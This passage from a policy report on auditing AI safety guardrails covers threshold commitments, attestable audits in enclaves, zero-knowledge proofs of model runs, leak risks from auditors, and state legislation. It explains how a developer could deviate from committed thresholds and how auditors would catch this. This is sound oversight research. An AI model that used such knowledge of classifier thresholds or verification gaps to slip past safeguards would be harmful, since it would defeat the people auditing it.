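- The developer publishes a new commitment every day, even if nothing has changed. Outsiders then can't tell when the threshold moves, but the auditor can later check every day of the year.
- Each commitment uses a new random value. If the developer reused r, an auditor who had learned it once could work out every later threshold from 101 guesses.
- The commitment also covers a hash of the classifier, because 0.70 may be much laxer after retraining.
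- The developer publishes the commitments in a log that it can't rewrite.

A commitment doesn't prove that the live guardrail used the committed threshold. A developer could commit to 0.70 every day while running at 0.90. The auditor's monthly test prompts would help detect this. In December, the auditor could watch the developer rescore June's prompts with the classifier it committed to in June. If a prompt scores 0.80, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.70 should have refused it. If the auditor's records show that it passed, either the threshold or the classifier differed from the committed one, or something else in the guardrail failed.

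### Attestable audits

An enclave, the protected area of a processor described earlier, can connect the tested system to the live one more directly. Schnabl and colleagues designed a system for this that they call attestable audits. It has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer loads it into an enclave that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the compressed model to the hash of the original.
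2. The auditor loads a test that it has agreed with a regulator, and the developer loads the model. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall result. It also signs a record that links this result to hashes of the model, the test questions and the scoring code, and publishes the record in a log.
3. When someone uses the model later, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

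The design hides the questions from the developer and the model from the auditor. The third stage also guards against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. To use the design for a guardrail, the developer would have to include the classifier and threshold in the hashes. If it hashed the threshold separately, it would again need to add a random value, because anyone who read the log could otherwise find the threshold within 101 guesses.

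Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter for the enclave.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| The same number of processors without an enclave | $2.61 | 52.6% |
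| Graphics processor without an enclave, model not compressed to four bits | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the comparison between ordinary processors without an enclave and the graphics processor.) A test that produced a million tokens would cost about $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the graphics processor. A large developer could easily afford the test, but the delay would matter. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

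The compressed model also scores more than seven points lower than the original on a knowledge test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the original model and use the audit of the compressed one as an approximation. Given the gap in accuracy, this seems risky for a guardrail, where a small change in scores can decide whether a request passes.

Frequent updates cause another difficulty, because the old audit no longer covers a classifier once retraining changes its hash. Nobody would want the fix for a newly found jailbreak to wait a week for a new audit. A regulator could let developers deploy an urgent fix immediately if they publish its hash at the same time and complete the audit within, say, two weeks.

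### Zero-knowledge proofs

Attestable audits require everyone to trust the company that makes the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using mathematics to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a test of a model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's parameters.
2. The evaluator sends the questions.
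3. The developer runs the model and returns the answers with a proof that the committed parameters produced them.
4. Anyone with the questions and answers can check the proof without seeing the parameters or running the model.

In this version the developer still sees the questions, so the evaluator can use them safely only once. Generating the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. In 2024, researchers reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, the hospital's 200 dosing questions would take 50 hours. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters and expected them to become practical only in the medium to long term.

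A classifier with 4 billion parameters is well within the size that zkLLM handled. Proving every decision would still be far too slow for a live service, but a developer could log the classifier's decisions and later prove a few that an auditor picks at random.

Proofs about the threshold alone are much easier because they don't involve running a model. A developer could prove that the threshold in today's commitment is between 0.68 and 0.75 without revealing the exact value. Anyone could check this proof without an auditor, and attackers would learn little that they couldn't have guessed. The proof wouldn't show that the live guardrail uses the committed value, so the auditor's test prompts would still be needed.

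### Do auditors make leaks more likely?

Every auditor who sees a secret might leak it. Suppose 20 employees know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and adding three auditors raises it to 21%. These percentages are invented, and the real increase could be larger, because an audit firm that works for several developers is an attractive target. According to Martinez, developers also often license information from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. Showing it to outsiders might break those contracts.

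According to The X Radio, Illinois lawmakers amended the bill after objections from Anthropic and others to clarify how auditors should protect proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

The objection that auditors might leak secrets is strongest for answer keys and classifier files, which are hard to replace. But an auditor can do useful work without a copy of either, by checking a sample of questions or testing the classifier on the developer's machines. The objection is weak for thresholds, because a guardrail that would fail if three auditors knew its threshold was 0.70 already relies too much on secrecy.

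Without an audit, outsiders can't find out how often a guardrail fails completely. Anthropic says in a footnote to its safeguards report that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expects such failures to be rare. An auditor could check this by counting the failures in the logs, without knowing the threshold or seeing the classifier.

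Sharing secrets with regulators requires more caution than sharing them with auditors, because an agency that stored unredacted documents from every large developer would be worth a government intelligence service's effort to hack. New York's earlier bill took a sensible approach, under which the developer would have kept the unredacted protocol and the attorney general could have asked to see it. California already requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, so it could adopt the same approach by adding a right to inspect that information.
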